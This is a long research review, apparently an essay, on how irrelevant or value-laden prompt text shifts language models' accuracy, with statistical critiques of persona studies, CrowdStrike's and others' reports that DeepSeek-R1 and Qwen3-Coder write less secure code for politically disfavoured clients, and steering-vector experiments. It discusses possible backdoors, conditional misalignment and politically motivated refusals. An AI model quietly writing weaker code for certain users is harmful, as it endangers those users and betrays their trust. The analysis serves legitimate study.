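In 14 of the 486 cases, the result was significantly positive, so every colour or every name improved on the baseline. In one of them, even the worst of the twelve names scored 20 points higher than no name. It seems unlikely that a name could improve a model's reasoning that much. The added sentence may instead have changed the layout of the replies, so that the program found more of the answers. Layout changes could also explain some of the large drops, if they made the program miss answers.

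### Rewording a neutral persona

In an earlier experiment, *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2025) used a different placebo, comparing 162 personas with 30 versions of "helpful assistant", such as "supportive aide" and "useful helper". Since these controls mean nearly the same thing, differences among them should mostly reflect sensitivity to wording. On each dataset, all seven models' scores varied more across the personas than across the controls, which mostly scored close to the no-persona baseline.

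The widest gap was 38.6 points on TruthfulQA, where GPT-3.5 scored highest as an asexual person and lowest as a person with a fascist ideology. This comparison also uses extremes, so it depends on the number of personas. Even if the two sets varied equally, the gap between the best and worst personas would be about 30% wider in a set of 162 than in a set of 30. When Luz de Araujo and Roth averaged scores across datasets, GPT-4 had the smallest gap, at 4.6 points.

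The ideology personas come closest to value prompts. On both TruthfulQA and MMLU, personas with democratic and liberal ideologies consistently outscored those with fascist, populist and nationalist ones. All of these personas use the same sentence form, so added text alone can't explain the ranking. The ranking is better evidence of a learned association than a drop in any single persona's score, although the researchers searched many rankings, including these, for consistent patterns.

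The "helpful assistant" controls may understate how much irrelevant text matters. Companies already train their models to act as helpful assistants, so the phrase roughly describes what the model does, while a favourite colour adds something unfamiliar to that role. This could explain why these controls stayed near the baseline while names and colours often did not, but the two studies also used different models and mostly different tasks.

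### Model size and corrective instructions

In a regression, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that model size had no significant effect on sensitivity to names or favourite colours. Mentioning a favourite colour significantly lowered Llama 3's performance on 11 tasks at 3 billion parameters and on 13 at 70 billion.

They then tried three ways to reduce the effect. The first added an instruction that attributes irrelevant to the task should not influence the model's reasoning, knowledge or output quality. The second had the model answer without a persona and then revise its answer with one. The third combined the two. Across all nine models, these methods failed to improve robustness and often harmed the smaller models. In the two largest, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, however, they brought the worst results significantly closer to zero.

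A capable model can therefore ignore an irrelevant detail better when the prompt tells it to, even though greater size alone didn't make it do so unprompted. The evidence that revision helps is less clear, because a second attempt may raise a score for reasons unrelated to the persona.

All nine models date from 2024, so their results may not hold for current ones. The placebo given to Claude Opus 5 had no detectable effect on the fish score, but that task differs too much from an exam to show that newer models have lost this sensitivity.

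### The cost of an expert persona

Added text can lower accuracy even when it describes the model as an expert. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* reports a baseline MMLU score of 71.6%. A persona of about five tokens (words or word fragments), such as "You are a mathematician", lowered the score to 68.0%, and one of about 150 tokens lowered it to 66.3%. The short persona lowered accuracy by about two thirds as much as the long one.

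The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so errors in extracting answers from written replies can't explain these losses. With more than 14,000 questions, sampling error is also too small to explain them.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the model. In this table of MMLU scores, the fourth column averages over eight expert personas and four general ones, such as a critic or a helpful assistant. The last column uses an expert persona chosen to match the subject.

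| Model | Default prompt | Empty system prompt | Average persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 71.3 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | not tested | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 64.0 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama 8B | 53.1 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 52.6 | 51.5 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The average persona lowered Mistral's score by 1.4 points and Llama 3.1's by as much as 19.3. A 15-point drop under a value prompt might therefore be unusual for Mistral but not for Llama 3.1.

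The third column shows a problem with the baseline. Many models come with a default system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request, and a persona may replace it. Llama 3.1 lost 4.4 points when the researchers left the system prompt empty, so part of the apparent drop in score from a persona may come from removing the default text. A report that a model had "no prompt" should state whether the researchers kept the default system prompt or left it empty.

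Expert personas helped with other goals. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether users can trick a model into helping with harmful requests, a long safety-monitor persona raised the share of refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%. Personas also improved scores, as judged by a language model, in five of eight categories of conversation and writing tasks, but lowered them in coding, mathematics and the humanities.

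The study suggests that a persona shifts the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. This would explain why refusals rose while exam scores fell, and why scores tended to fall further in models trained more to follow system prompts. The researchers did not test this mechanism directly, but they used the pattern to build PRISM, a method that trains useful persona behaviour into a model and activates it only for some requests. In Qwen2.5, PRISM activated the behaviour for about 6% of exam questions and 73% to 78% of safety tests.

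Luz de Araujo and colleagues found a more favourable effect of expertise on accuracy. In their regression, personas with a speciality matched to each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilisation for a question on that subject, significantly raised accuracy. They used some of the same models but different exams, and they scored written replies instead of letter probabilities. The effect of an expert persona evidently varies too much for a researcher to subtract a standard figure from a value prompt's effect, so the placebo has to run on the same model and task, with the same scoring.

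### What a value prompt has to beat

The change from the no-prompt baseline can be split into three parts:

shift = effect of adding any persona or preference + effect of the particular wording + effect of the value

If mentioning a favourite colour typically lowers accuracy by four points, the same drop under a value prompt is no evidence about the value. The ARC-Easy losses under personality labels have this weakness because there is no placebo to compare them with. The results of *Bias Runs Deep* are stronger evidence because its "Human" persona served as a placebo.

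An opposed-pair contrast removes the effect of adding a preference, because both prompts add one. It doesn't remove the effect of the specific words, which still differ between the prompts. One favourite colour can lower accuracy more than another, but this doesn't show that the model has a bias for green over red. Using several wordings of each value would reduce this problem.

A single placebo also leaves the effect of wording uncertain, so a researcher needs a set of them. If the value has no effect, its prompt is as likely as any placebo to score lowest. With twelve placebos, this would happen by chance in one of thirteen experiments (7.7%), and reducing that to 5% takes nineteen placebos. The researcher should compare the value prompt with the whole set, because a score above the lowest placebo can still be unusually low, and a score below the placebo average may not be unusual.

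Passing this test wouldn't prove that the model is biased for or against a value, since the shift could also have been caused by advice in the prompt about how to work or by an association with a social group.

### A defect without a direction

Sensitivity to irrelevant text is also a flaw in the model, although calling it an artefact makes it sound like the experimenter's mistake. A chemistry answer should not depend on a favourite colour, and users often include irrelevant details. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested prompts that described the user rather than the model. Across six models and five sets of factual questions, descriptions unrelated to the question typically lowered accuracy. In the worst case, a model lost 55% of its baseline accuracy on biomedical research questions. Descriptions that matched the topic sometimes raised accuracy.

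If accuracy tends to fall across names, colours and many tasks, the model may have a disposition to answer less accurately when a prompt gives it a persona. That disposition would be inherent in the sense that it comes from the model's training and not from any value in the prompt. But a bias towards a value means favouring one value over another, such as caution over boldness, and answering chemistry questions less accurately when the prompt assigns green as a favourite colour doesn't show such a preference.

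Sensitivity to names could still be unfair if the same names consistently produced the lowest scores across tasks. The robustness metric can't show this because it records only the lowest score, without the name that produced it.

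## Political references and the security of code

The client's location is irrelevant to most programming tasks. Yet CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 seemed to write less secure programs when a few words about the client mentioned places or groups that are politically sensitive in China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025.

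These prompts change only the model's client and keep the model as "a helpful assistant", so they assign it neither values nor a persona. Since the model has no character to imitate, a real drop in quality would be better evidence of bias than a persona's low exam score. But CrowdStrike is an American security company with a commercial interest in showing that AI coding tools carry hidden risks, and its publication leaves out the tasks and most of the results.

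### A few words about the client

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code", and most versions added a context, a political reference or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The 12 contexts and 9 references, with "none" counted as an option in each list, made 108 combinations. Adding 13 named organisations, including CrowdStrike itself, brought the total to 121.

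CrowdStrike ran each task five times under every version, which produced 30,250 responses per model (121 × 50 × 5). A second language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters on DeepSeek's own app could not affect the results.

CrowdStrike found that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with nothing added to the prompt, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. It also found that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong.

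CrowdStrike compares R1 with two unnamed open models from Western companies, one with 70 billion parameters and one with 120 billion that reasons before it answers. Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. A smaller version of R1, which DeepSeek made by training a Llama model on R1's responses, often showed even more extreme differences than R1. But CrowdStrike doesn't report how often any of these models wrote vulnerable code under the political references, so the comparison supports a difference in refusals but provides little evidence about security.

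CrowdStrike's examples are striking but can't fill this gap. When R1 wrote a PayPal payment script for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. When the prompt didn't mention the institution, R1 wrote a secure script. A single pair of scripts could differ this much by chance. In a follow-up, R1 repeatedly built a web app from a prompt about Uyghurs, and every version had severe flaws. R1's website for a football fan club had milder flaws, but CrowdStrike doesn't report how often they occurred.

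### Whether the rise could be chance

CrowdStrike describes the rise from 19% to 27.2% as "almost 50%". It is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline. If each condition has 250 independent responses (50 tasks × 5 repeats), the uncertainty in the difference is:

standard error = √(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 3.75 percentage points

The rise is then about 2.2 standard errors, which corresponds to a p value of 0.03. But five responses to the same task are not independent. If R1 nearly always makes the same mistake on a given task, the repeats add almost no information, and each condition has closer to 50 independent observations than 250. With 50, the rise would be only one standard error. Both conditions use the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would cancel out differences in difficulty and recover some precision, but CrowdStrike doesn't publish the results by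 task.

The baseline is also a poor match for the Tibet prompt, which adds both a type of system and a place. CrowdStrike treats all the added text as irrelevant to the tasks, but a programmer might reasonably write different code for an industrial control system. Figures from CrowdStrike's tests that first appeared in the Washington Post allow a closer comparison. According to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, 22.8% of R1's code for an industrial control system had flaws when the prompt named no political group or place. If this figure comes from the same data, the industrial context accounts for 3.8 points of the rise and Tibet for 4.4. The Tibet difference is only 1.1 standard errors, so on these numbers the study's best-known result is weak evidence that mentioning Tibet matters.

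The result for the Islamic State is much stronger. Code for an industrial control system run by that group had flaws 42.1% of the time. No whole number out of 250 gives that percentage, so CrowdStrike probably left out refusals, which made up 61% of responses for the group. Even with the roughly 100 responses that would remain, 42.1% is more than three standard errors above 22.8%.

Comparing 120 versions of the prompt with the baseline at the 5% level would produce about six false alarms if none of the added text had any effect. CrowdStrike reports "several" significant results, without saying how many or mentioning a correction. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, a difference would have to reach about 3.5 standard errors, so the Tibet rate would have to be roughly 33% instead of 27.2%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among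 results declared significant. The Tibet result would be significant under this method only if about 70 of the 120 comparisons had p values at least as small.

This kind of correction treats each result separately, so it ignores that several related references gave similar results. If chance were responsible, false alarms should also turn up for harmless contexts, and about half of all false alarms should show safer code. Finding less secure code for Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong is therefore better evidence than finding it for only one of them. The three results aren't independent, though, because all the conditions share one baseline. CrowdStrike also gives no results for Hong Kong or the South China Sea, where the same pattern should appear.

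CrowdStrike's data could largely settle the matter. Each reference appears in 12 contexts, so there are 3,000 responses to prompts that mention Tibet and 3,000 to prompts with the same contexts but no political reference. An average gap of 4.4 points between the two sets would be nearly four standard errors, assuming the responses are independent. Comparing Tibet with "based in the USA" would be a further check, since both prompts name a place.

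### Other tests of R1 and later models

An independent attempt to reproduce the effect in R1 failed. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a researcher who posts as gersonkroiz describes several designs. One compared two of CrowdStrike's references with a control on 20 tasks, with five runs of each. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference, whether the judge scored from 1 to 5 or answered a yes-or-no question. Even a long description of a company that promotes Falun Gong didn't produce the effect.

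The failed replication is weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding, because 100 responses per condition are too few. A real rise from 19% to 27.2% would reach significance less than a third of the time with a sample that size. About 85% of the replication's baseline code was also already vulnerable, which left little room for a rise. The same model had a baseline of 19% in CrowdStrike's test, so these rates depend heavily on the tasks and on what counts as vulnerable. CrowdStrike hasn't published its tasks or its cut-off score for vulnerable code.

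The largest follow-up on newer models is *What's in America's Code?* (2026) by Booz Allen, an American defence contractor that uses the results to argue for banning Chinese models from government work. In May 2026, it tested four Chinese models and one American one with the same form of prompt as CrowdStrike. When the client was a US federal agency, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, stayed flat for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, a successor to R1, also rose, one by 5% and the other by 20%.

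Booz Allen gives no margin of error for these figures. Because of refusals, it scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. Spread evenly over five models and 27 versions of the prompt, that would be fewer than eight runs for each combination, so a rise of 5% or 20% could easily be noise. Booz Allen did test a prompt that mentions a financial institution in Tibet, but it doesn't publish the change in vulnerabilities for that prompt, so its results don't confirm or contradict CrowdStrike's main example.

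Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports a better-controlled test of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder. His company, Hirundo, also has a stake in the result because it publishes a modified version of the model. The model repeatedly built the same web service, where users log in and store a secret, and only the named client changed. Hirundo attacked each running app with ready-made exploits instead of asking a judge, and counted the app as hackable if any exploit worked.

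*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that 70% of the apps for a US defence contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. When the prompt included a security instruction, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral clients. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for neutral clients.

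The comparison between the two contractors is the cleanest of these tests because it keeps the type of organisation fixed and changes only the country. With 190 apps for each client, the 11-point gap is a little over two standard errors. That is about as strong as CrowdStrike's result for Tibet, but CrowdStrike had 120 other comparisons in which a gap could have appeared by chance. Hirundo's gap may not extend far beyond this task, because the company chose the task that showed the clearest gap among 11 in a small trial. Nobody outside Hirundo had replicated the result by 1 November 2026.

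### Why the code might get worse

If the effect is real, it has at least four possible explanations. A fifth possibility is that the judge is biased and the code didn't change at all.

| Explanation | How it would work | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Training to follow official values | The model learns to give less help to people whom the Chinese state opposes | Code worsens only for clients whom Chinese officials oppose, and not for similar clients elsewhere |
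| Spillover of negative associations | The model links certain names with bad things, and the link affects all its work for them | Code worsens for any group with a bad reputation, and so do unrelated tasks such as translation |
| Partly suppressed refusal | The model begins to refuse, then complies with a poor answer | Among answers to the same prompt, those with hesitation in the reasoning have more flaws |
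| Thin training material | The model has seen little good code connected with the place | Code worsens for any obscure place, including politically harmless ones |
| Biased judge | The judge scores the same code more harshly when it mentions Tibet | Scores change when only the name in a finished program changes |

Official values clearly affect what Chinese models refuse to do. China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, require them to "adhere to core socialist values". The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* lists twenty coding tasks for US agencies. Eleven concern China, and each of the other nine repeats one of those with Russia in China's place. According to the appendix, every Chinese model refused the China version and completed the Russia version in every case. This overstates the pattern, since Booz Allen's own chart of refusals on such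 tasks shows at least one Chinese model refusing no more than 8% of the time. Paired tasks are still a good way to separate loyalty to China from general caution about military work, and researchers could use them to study code security too.

Writing insecure code goes further than refusing to help. CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write such code, and Booz Allen has no proof of intent either. Luria nevertheless describes both companies' findings as early evidence of backdoors, although Booz Allen said it had found none.

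CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is that training R1 to follow official values may have unintentionally taught it to associate "Falun Gong" or "Uyghurs" with negative characteristics, so it behaved badly when those words appeared. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless data seemed well behaved in ordinary tests but gave misaligned answers when the system prompt mentioned coding. The effect appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

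So training can cause bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts. But the experiment runs in the opposite direction from CrowdStrike's proposal, since it starts with insecure code and ends with bad answers to other questions. A direct test would train a model to disapprove of an invented group, without any code in the training data, and then check the security of the programs it writes for that group.

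The Islamic State results fit spillover better than loyalty to China alone, because the group has a terrible reputation almost everywhere. They also fit a partly suppressed refusal, since R1 refused most requests for the group and wrote poor code in many of the rest. R1's reasoning shows that it can be close to refusing even when it seems ready to help. In some of the Falun Gong cases, the reasoning described the group as sensitive, turned to the technical side and included a detailed plan, but R1 still refused. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work but still wrote the code, with six references to software packages that don't exist. One case can't show that hesitation caused the errors. Comparing completed answers with and without signs of hesitation would be a much better test, and it is possible because researchers can read the reasoning of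 R1 and several other models.

Tom's Hardware mentions a less political explanation, which is that models have little training material for some groups. A model has probably seen far more code written for American companies than for Tibetan ones, which would fit with R1 writing its most secure code for American clients. But this explanation can't easily account for Qwen3-Coder writing weaker code for a US contractor than for a Chinese one, unless its training material favoured China.

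CrowdStrike's judge is a particular worry because its error rate is about as large as the effect being measured. Checked against a human annotator's scores for 85 randomly chosen responses, the judge was 91% accurate, which is about eight errors. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed flaws and false alarms, was 0.89. These figures imply that the annotator found between 36% and 49% of the sample vulnerable, about twice R1's baseline rate. The sample may therefore have included code from weaker models, in which case the judge's accuracy on R1's code is unknown.

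Errors that are equally common in every condition would make a real difference look smaller. If the judge missed 9% of flaws and wrongly flagged 9% of sound programs, the measured difference would shrink by 18%. But unequal errors could create a difference where none exists. If the judge wrongly flagged one more sound program in ten when the client was in Tibet, that alone could produce the whole 8.2-point rise. The human check was too small to detect this, since an even sample of 85 would include about eight responses to prompts that mention Tibet. Hiding the client's name from the judge would help, but the code might contain it, for instance in a page title. Hirundo's exploits avoid this problem, so a biased judge can't explain the gap in Qwen3-Coder.

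Hirundo also tried to test the cause by further training Qwen3-Coder to remove its alignment with the Chinese government's positions. According to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*, the procedure cut the share of censored, biased or propagandistic answers on Hirundo's own test from 46.6% to 4.0%. Afterwards, none of the three differences in code security remained statistically significant. This favours the two explanations based on value training over the one based on thin training material, since the procedure presumably didn't teach the model more about American software. The result doesn't distinguish deliberate training from spillover, because removing the alignment should remove the effects of either.

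The modified model still had one significant gap, between the US contractor and neutral clients. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the type of organisation now matters instead of the country. Further training of any kind might also have weakened the original gaps. A copy of Qwen3-Coder put through the same procedure on an unrelated subject would serve as a control.

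## Prompted and built-in values inside the model

Hirundo's retraining narrowed the gaps in Qwen3-Coder's code, but it didn't reveal what inside the model had linked a client's country to security. Researchers can study such links more directly by recording the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing a reply. They can then compare the numbers when a prompt tells the model to express a value with those when it expresses the same value unprompted. If the numbers match, the prompt activates something the model already has, so its effects are evidence about the model. If they differ, some of those effects may exist only because of the prompt.

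Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for Schwartz's ten values in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They mainly tested three small open models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) and repeated some tests on four others with up to 32 billion. The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so outside researchers can't apply it to closed models such as Claude.

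### Finding a value in the activations

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each one. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each list has 3,584 entries. Each layer in turn processes the lists and adds its results to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Each list also describes a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension per entry, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

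To find the direction for each value, Han and colleagues collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots, all relevant to Schwartz's values. Each model answered them with an empty system prompt, and again with a system prompt that assigned a value, such as "You value Stimulation", and defined it. The researchers used five templates and 100 wordings of each definition, so the results don't depend on a single phrasing. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each answer expressed the value. Within each condition, they calculated:

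value vector = average activations in answers that express the value − average activations in answers that do not

The built-in vector is computed from answers given without a value prompt, and the prompted vector from answers given with one. The built-in vector, which Han and colleagues call "intrinsic", shows only that the model sometimes expresses a value without being told to. It isn't evidence of a default lean, because each model has a built-in vector for each of the ten values, including opposed ones such as power and universalism. To find a lean, a researcher could measure how far the model's activations point along the vector during ordinary tasks.

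The vectors also depend on how GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers. In a check of 300 items, human annotators agreed with its labels 91.5% of the time, ranging from 85% for self-direction to 98% for universalism. A larger problem is that the two groups of answers may differ in more than the value. For example, one answer labelled as expressing achievement gives advice on getting a higher salary, while one labelled as not expressing it explains how to stop tying self-worth to productivity. The built-in vector for achievement may therefore represent talk about careers as well as the value. Averaging over thousands of questions removes accidental differences, but not topics that regularly accompany a value. Comparing different answers to the same question would better separate the value from the topic.

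### Splitting the vectors

For each value, the built-in and prompted vectors point in partly similar directions. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is unlikely to be chance. To find out what each vector contains beyond the overlap, Han and colleagues used projection, which is like measuring the shadow that one arrow casts on another. If b is the built-in vector and p the prompted one, then:

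distinct part of p = p − (p · b / b · b) × b

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. Swapping p and b gives the distinct part of the built-in vector. In a two-dimensional example with b = (4, 0) and p = (3, 3), p · b is 12 and b · b is 16, so the part of p that lies along b is three quarters of b, or (3, 0). Subtracting that from p leaves its distinct part, (0, 3).

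| | Built-in vector | Prompted vector |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | (4, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Part that lies along the other vector | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| Distinct part | (2, −2) | (0, 3) |

The distinct parts in this example point partly in opposite directions because their second entries have opposite signs. This happens whenever the original vectors overlap. Adding the distinct built-in part to a model's activations therefore also removes some of what is specific to the prompt.

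In another analysis, the researchers calculated a shared direction between the two vectors and a perpendicular line that captures how they differ. They treated one end of this line as unique to built-in expression and the other as unique to prompted expression. Moving towards one end therefore always means moving away from the other, which makes it hard to establish two separate mechanisms. A feature of built-in expression could simply be the absence of something that prompts add.

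The shared directions seem to carry the meaning of the values. When Han and colleagues mapped the shared directions for all ten values in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the four higher-order groups matched Schwartz's circle with a fit of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Random directions reached 0.56, because the procedure rotates and scales the map to get the best fit. For the ten separate values, the fit was 0.29, compared with 0.23 for random directions. Both fits are better than chance in this model, but the 0.71 is less striking when compared with its random baseline.

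The researchers also looked at neurons, the small units inside a layer that respond to particular patterns and add to the residual stream. Many more of the relevant neurons aligned with the shared direction than with either end of the contrast. The strongest shared neurons for universalism, for example, respond to societal ideals and collective welfare. But only 5% to 9% of the selected neurons had a recognisable connection with values.

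### Adding a value without a prompt

A direction that correlates with a value might not cause the model to express it. Han and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream at every token while the model answers. The table shows how much steering raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's scores for the target value, averaged over the ten values. The questionnaire is scored from 1 to 6. In the free-answer version, the model replied in its own words and GPT-4o scored the reply from 0 to 10.

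| Vector added | Questionnaire in English | Questionnaire in five languages | Free answers in five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Distinct part of built-in | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Distinct part of prompted | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The vectors came from English answers but also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they contain more than English keywords. The built-in vector works almost as well as the prompted one, which supports the idea that a value prompt partly activates what the model already has. But the prompted vector keeps about three quarters of its effect on the questionnaire after its overlap with the built-in vector is removed. In free answers it keeps only half, the same share as the built-in vector. Prompting may therefore be stronger largely because it gets the model to give the ratings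 that a questionnaire calls for.

Steering also affected choices in MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. The prompted vector for power raised power-seeking by 11.3% and the built-in one raised it by 6.6%, while both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3%. These vectors can therefore influence actions as well as self-descriptions. However, the games are full of moral choices, so they aren't neutral tasks.

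The results are less consistent in the smallest model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, where steering with built-in vectors raised questionnaire scores in English but lowered them in the other four languages. In the four additional models, built-in and prompted vectors both raised average scores, and the prompted vectors always raised them more.

Steering also affected at least one neutral task. The more strongly the researchers pushed along a value vector, the lower the model scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They chose the strongest setting that lowered the score by fewer than 5 points. Any large change to a model's activations might cause a similar drop, so this result doesn't establish that holding a value interferes with knowledge. Adding a random vector of equal length instead would show how much of the drop is specific to values.

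Steering raised a model's score on a value less when the score started higher, with a correlation of −0.66 for built-in vectors and −0.74 for prompted ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling, since a score near 6 has little room to rise. Random error would add to the pattern, because a starting score that is low by chance makes the later rise look larger. The correlation is therefore only weak evidence that the models are biased toward or against particular values.

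### Varied wording and obedience

Answers steered with built-in vectors used more varied language than those steered with prompted vectors. The ratio of different word pairs to all word pairs was 0.36 for built-in vectors and 0.34 for prompted ones. The gap was much wider for the vectors' distinct parts, at 0.40 and 0.20. When steering towards achievement, the built-in vector often produced words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector often produced "achievement" and "goals". Unsteered answers were also slightly more varied without a value prompt than with one.

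Prompts might narrow the wording simply because they name the value. To test this, Han and colleagues wrote prompts that described only behaviour, such as seeking out difficult tasks and setting demanding goals. They report that variety recovered slightly, but their figures show a substantial recovery. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 0.28 to 0.35, the same as for built-in vectors in that test. On other measures of variety, the behavioural prompts closed between half and nine tenths of the gap. However, when the researchers calculated which words each vector directly favours, the vectors from behavioural prompts still favoured a much narrower set than the built-in vectors did. Naming the value therefore explains much of the repetitive wording, but probably not all of it.

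The finding most relevant to neutral tasks is that a large part of what a value prompt adds is the same whichever value it names. For each value, the researchers subtracted the built-in vector from the prompted one. The ten difference vectors pointed in similar directions, whereas they should have little in common if each prompt affected only its own value. Their average similarity was 0.48, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical, and their average accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance among them.

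Han and colleagues interpret this common part as a general tendency to comply with instructions. The way they calculated the vectors makes this plausible. When a prompt tells the model to value security, the answers that express security are also the ones that follow the prompt. The difference between these answers and the rest therefore captures compliance as well as the value. Without a value prompt, the model has no such instruction to follow. Taking this difference also cancels any effect that the added text has on all answers equally, so these vectors can't replace a placebo prompt.

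Adding the common direction to the activations made models more likely to obey system prompts that urged them to answer harmful requests. The researchers then tried it on two tasks unrelated to values. In one, the model had to translate an English sentence about a worker of unstated gender into Spanish or French and make the worker, for instance, a woman. The other was IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword or staying within a length limit.

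| Task and model | No steering | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Qwen 7B | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| Translation, Llama 8B | 46% | 45% | 52% |
| IFEval, Qwen 7B | 28.5% | 29.2% | 30.4% |
| IFEval, Llama 8B | 30.3% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| IFEval, Qwen 1.5B | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.6% |

Both models followed the gender instruction somewhat more often, mostly at the higher steering strength. On IFEval, one model improved slightly and the other two lost about half their score or more. Han and colleagues suggest that the common direction changes how a model uses its existing abilities without adding new ones. That would explain why a model didn't improve, but not why Llama, which could already satisfy 30% of the instructions, lost half of that. Steering may have damaged the precise control these tasks require. The evidence for a compliance effect is therefore good when a system prompt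 assigns a role but weak for neutral instructions.

The part common to all value prompts could explain some shifts on neutral tasks. A model that writes a packing program has little occasion to express benevolence or tradition, so the part of the prompt about a specific value should have little effect. The common part could still affect how the model reads its instructions, chooses its words and recalls facts. Prompts for opposite values might then change the program in the same way. This mechanism might also help explain why models lose accuracy under many kinds of persona text.

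Contrasting two opposed value prompts should cancel most of this common part, since both prompts contain it. The difference between openness and conservation on the fish problem is therefore unlikely to come from general compliance, though it could come from complying with different working advice. Researchers could test the account on an open coding model with no value prompt. Adding the common direction should reproduce the changes that all value prompts cause, and adding the shared direction for openness should reproduce those specific to openness.

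### Personality traits without persona text

Another advantage of steering for neutral tasks is that it can change a model's apparent character without adding text to the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, used it to measure the effect of personality on six benchmarks. They steered the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety). These traits are not values, although openness, meaning curiosity and imagination, partly overlaps with Schwartz's openness to change.

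For each trait, the researchers compared how often each neuron was active on samples showing a high or a low level of the trait. To induce high extraversion, for example, they amplified the neurons that were more active on the high samples and suppressed those more active on the low ones. They did the reverse to induce low extraversion. Five traits at two levels each gave ten conditions, which they compared with the unsteered model on the same questions at temperature zero.

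The benchmarks were IFEval, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), two tests of knowledge (GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) and two tests of multi-step reasoning (BBH and MuSR). Across four models from different companies, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, average IFEval scores rose by 10.9 to 15.1 points under all ten conditions. Average BBH scores fell under all ten, with the largest drop for low extraversion, 39.5 points from an unsteered average of about 62.

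When opposite traits, such as anxiety and calm, both worsen a model's reasoning, the likelier cause is a general disturbance from changing its neurons, rather than the traits themselves. Chen and colleagues instead describe persona induction as a "global modulator of cognitive state". To support that, they would need a control in which they changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same amount, but they report no such control.

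Disturbance explains the fall in reasoning scores more easily than the rise in IFEval scores, since damage rarely makes a model better at following instructions. In tests by Han and colleagues, a different kind of steering halved the IFEval scores of a closely related Llama model. Part of the rise might come from unsteered scores that were too low. The unsteered 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 41.4% on IFEval, below the 7-billion-parameter version's 44.6%, although it did better on the other five benchmarks. Something in the test setup, such as the prompt format, may have lowered the unsteered scores, and steering may have offset it.

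To isolate a trait's effect, Chen and colleagues subtracted each model's score under the low level of the trait from its score under the high level. This opposed-pair contrast cancels out any disturbance that both levels cause equally.

| Trait | Average gap, high minus low (points) | Average size of the gap, ignoring its direction | Comparisons that match the average direction |
|---|---|---|---|
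| Openness | +11.17 | 11.96 | 90.5% |
| Extraversion | +10.42 | 11.70 | 90.5% |
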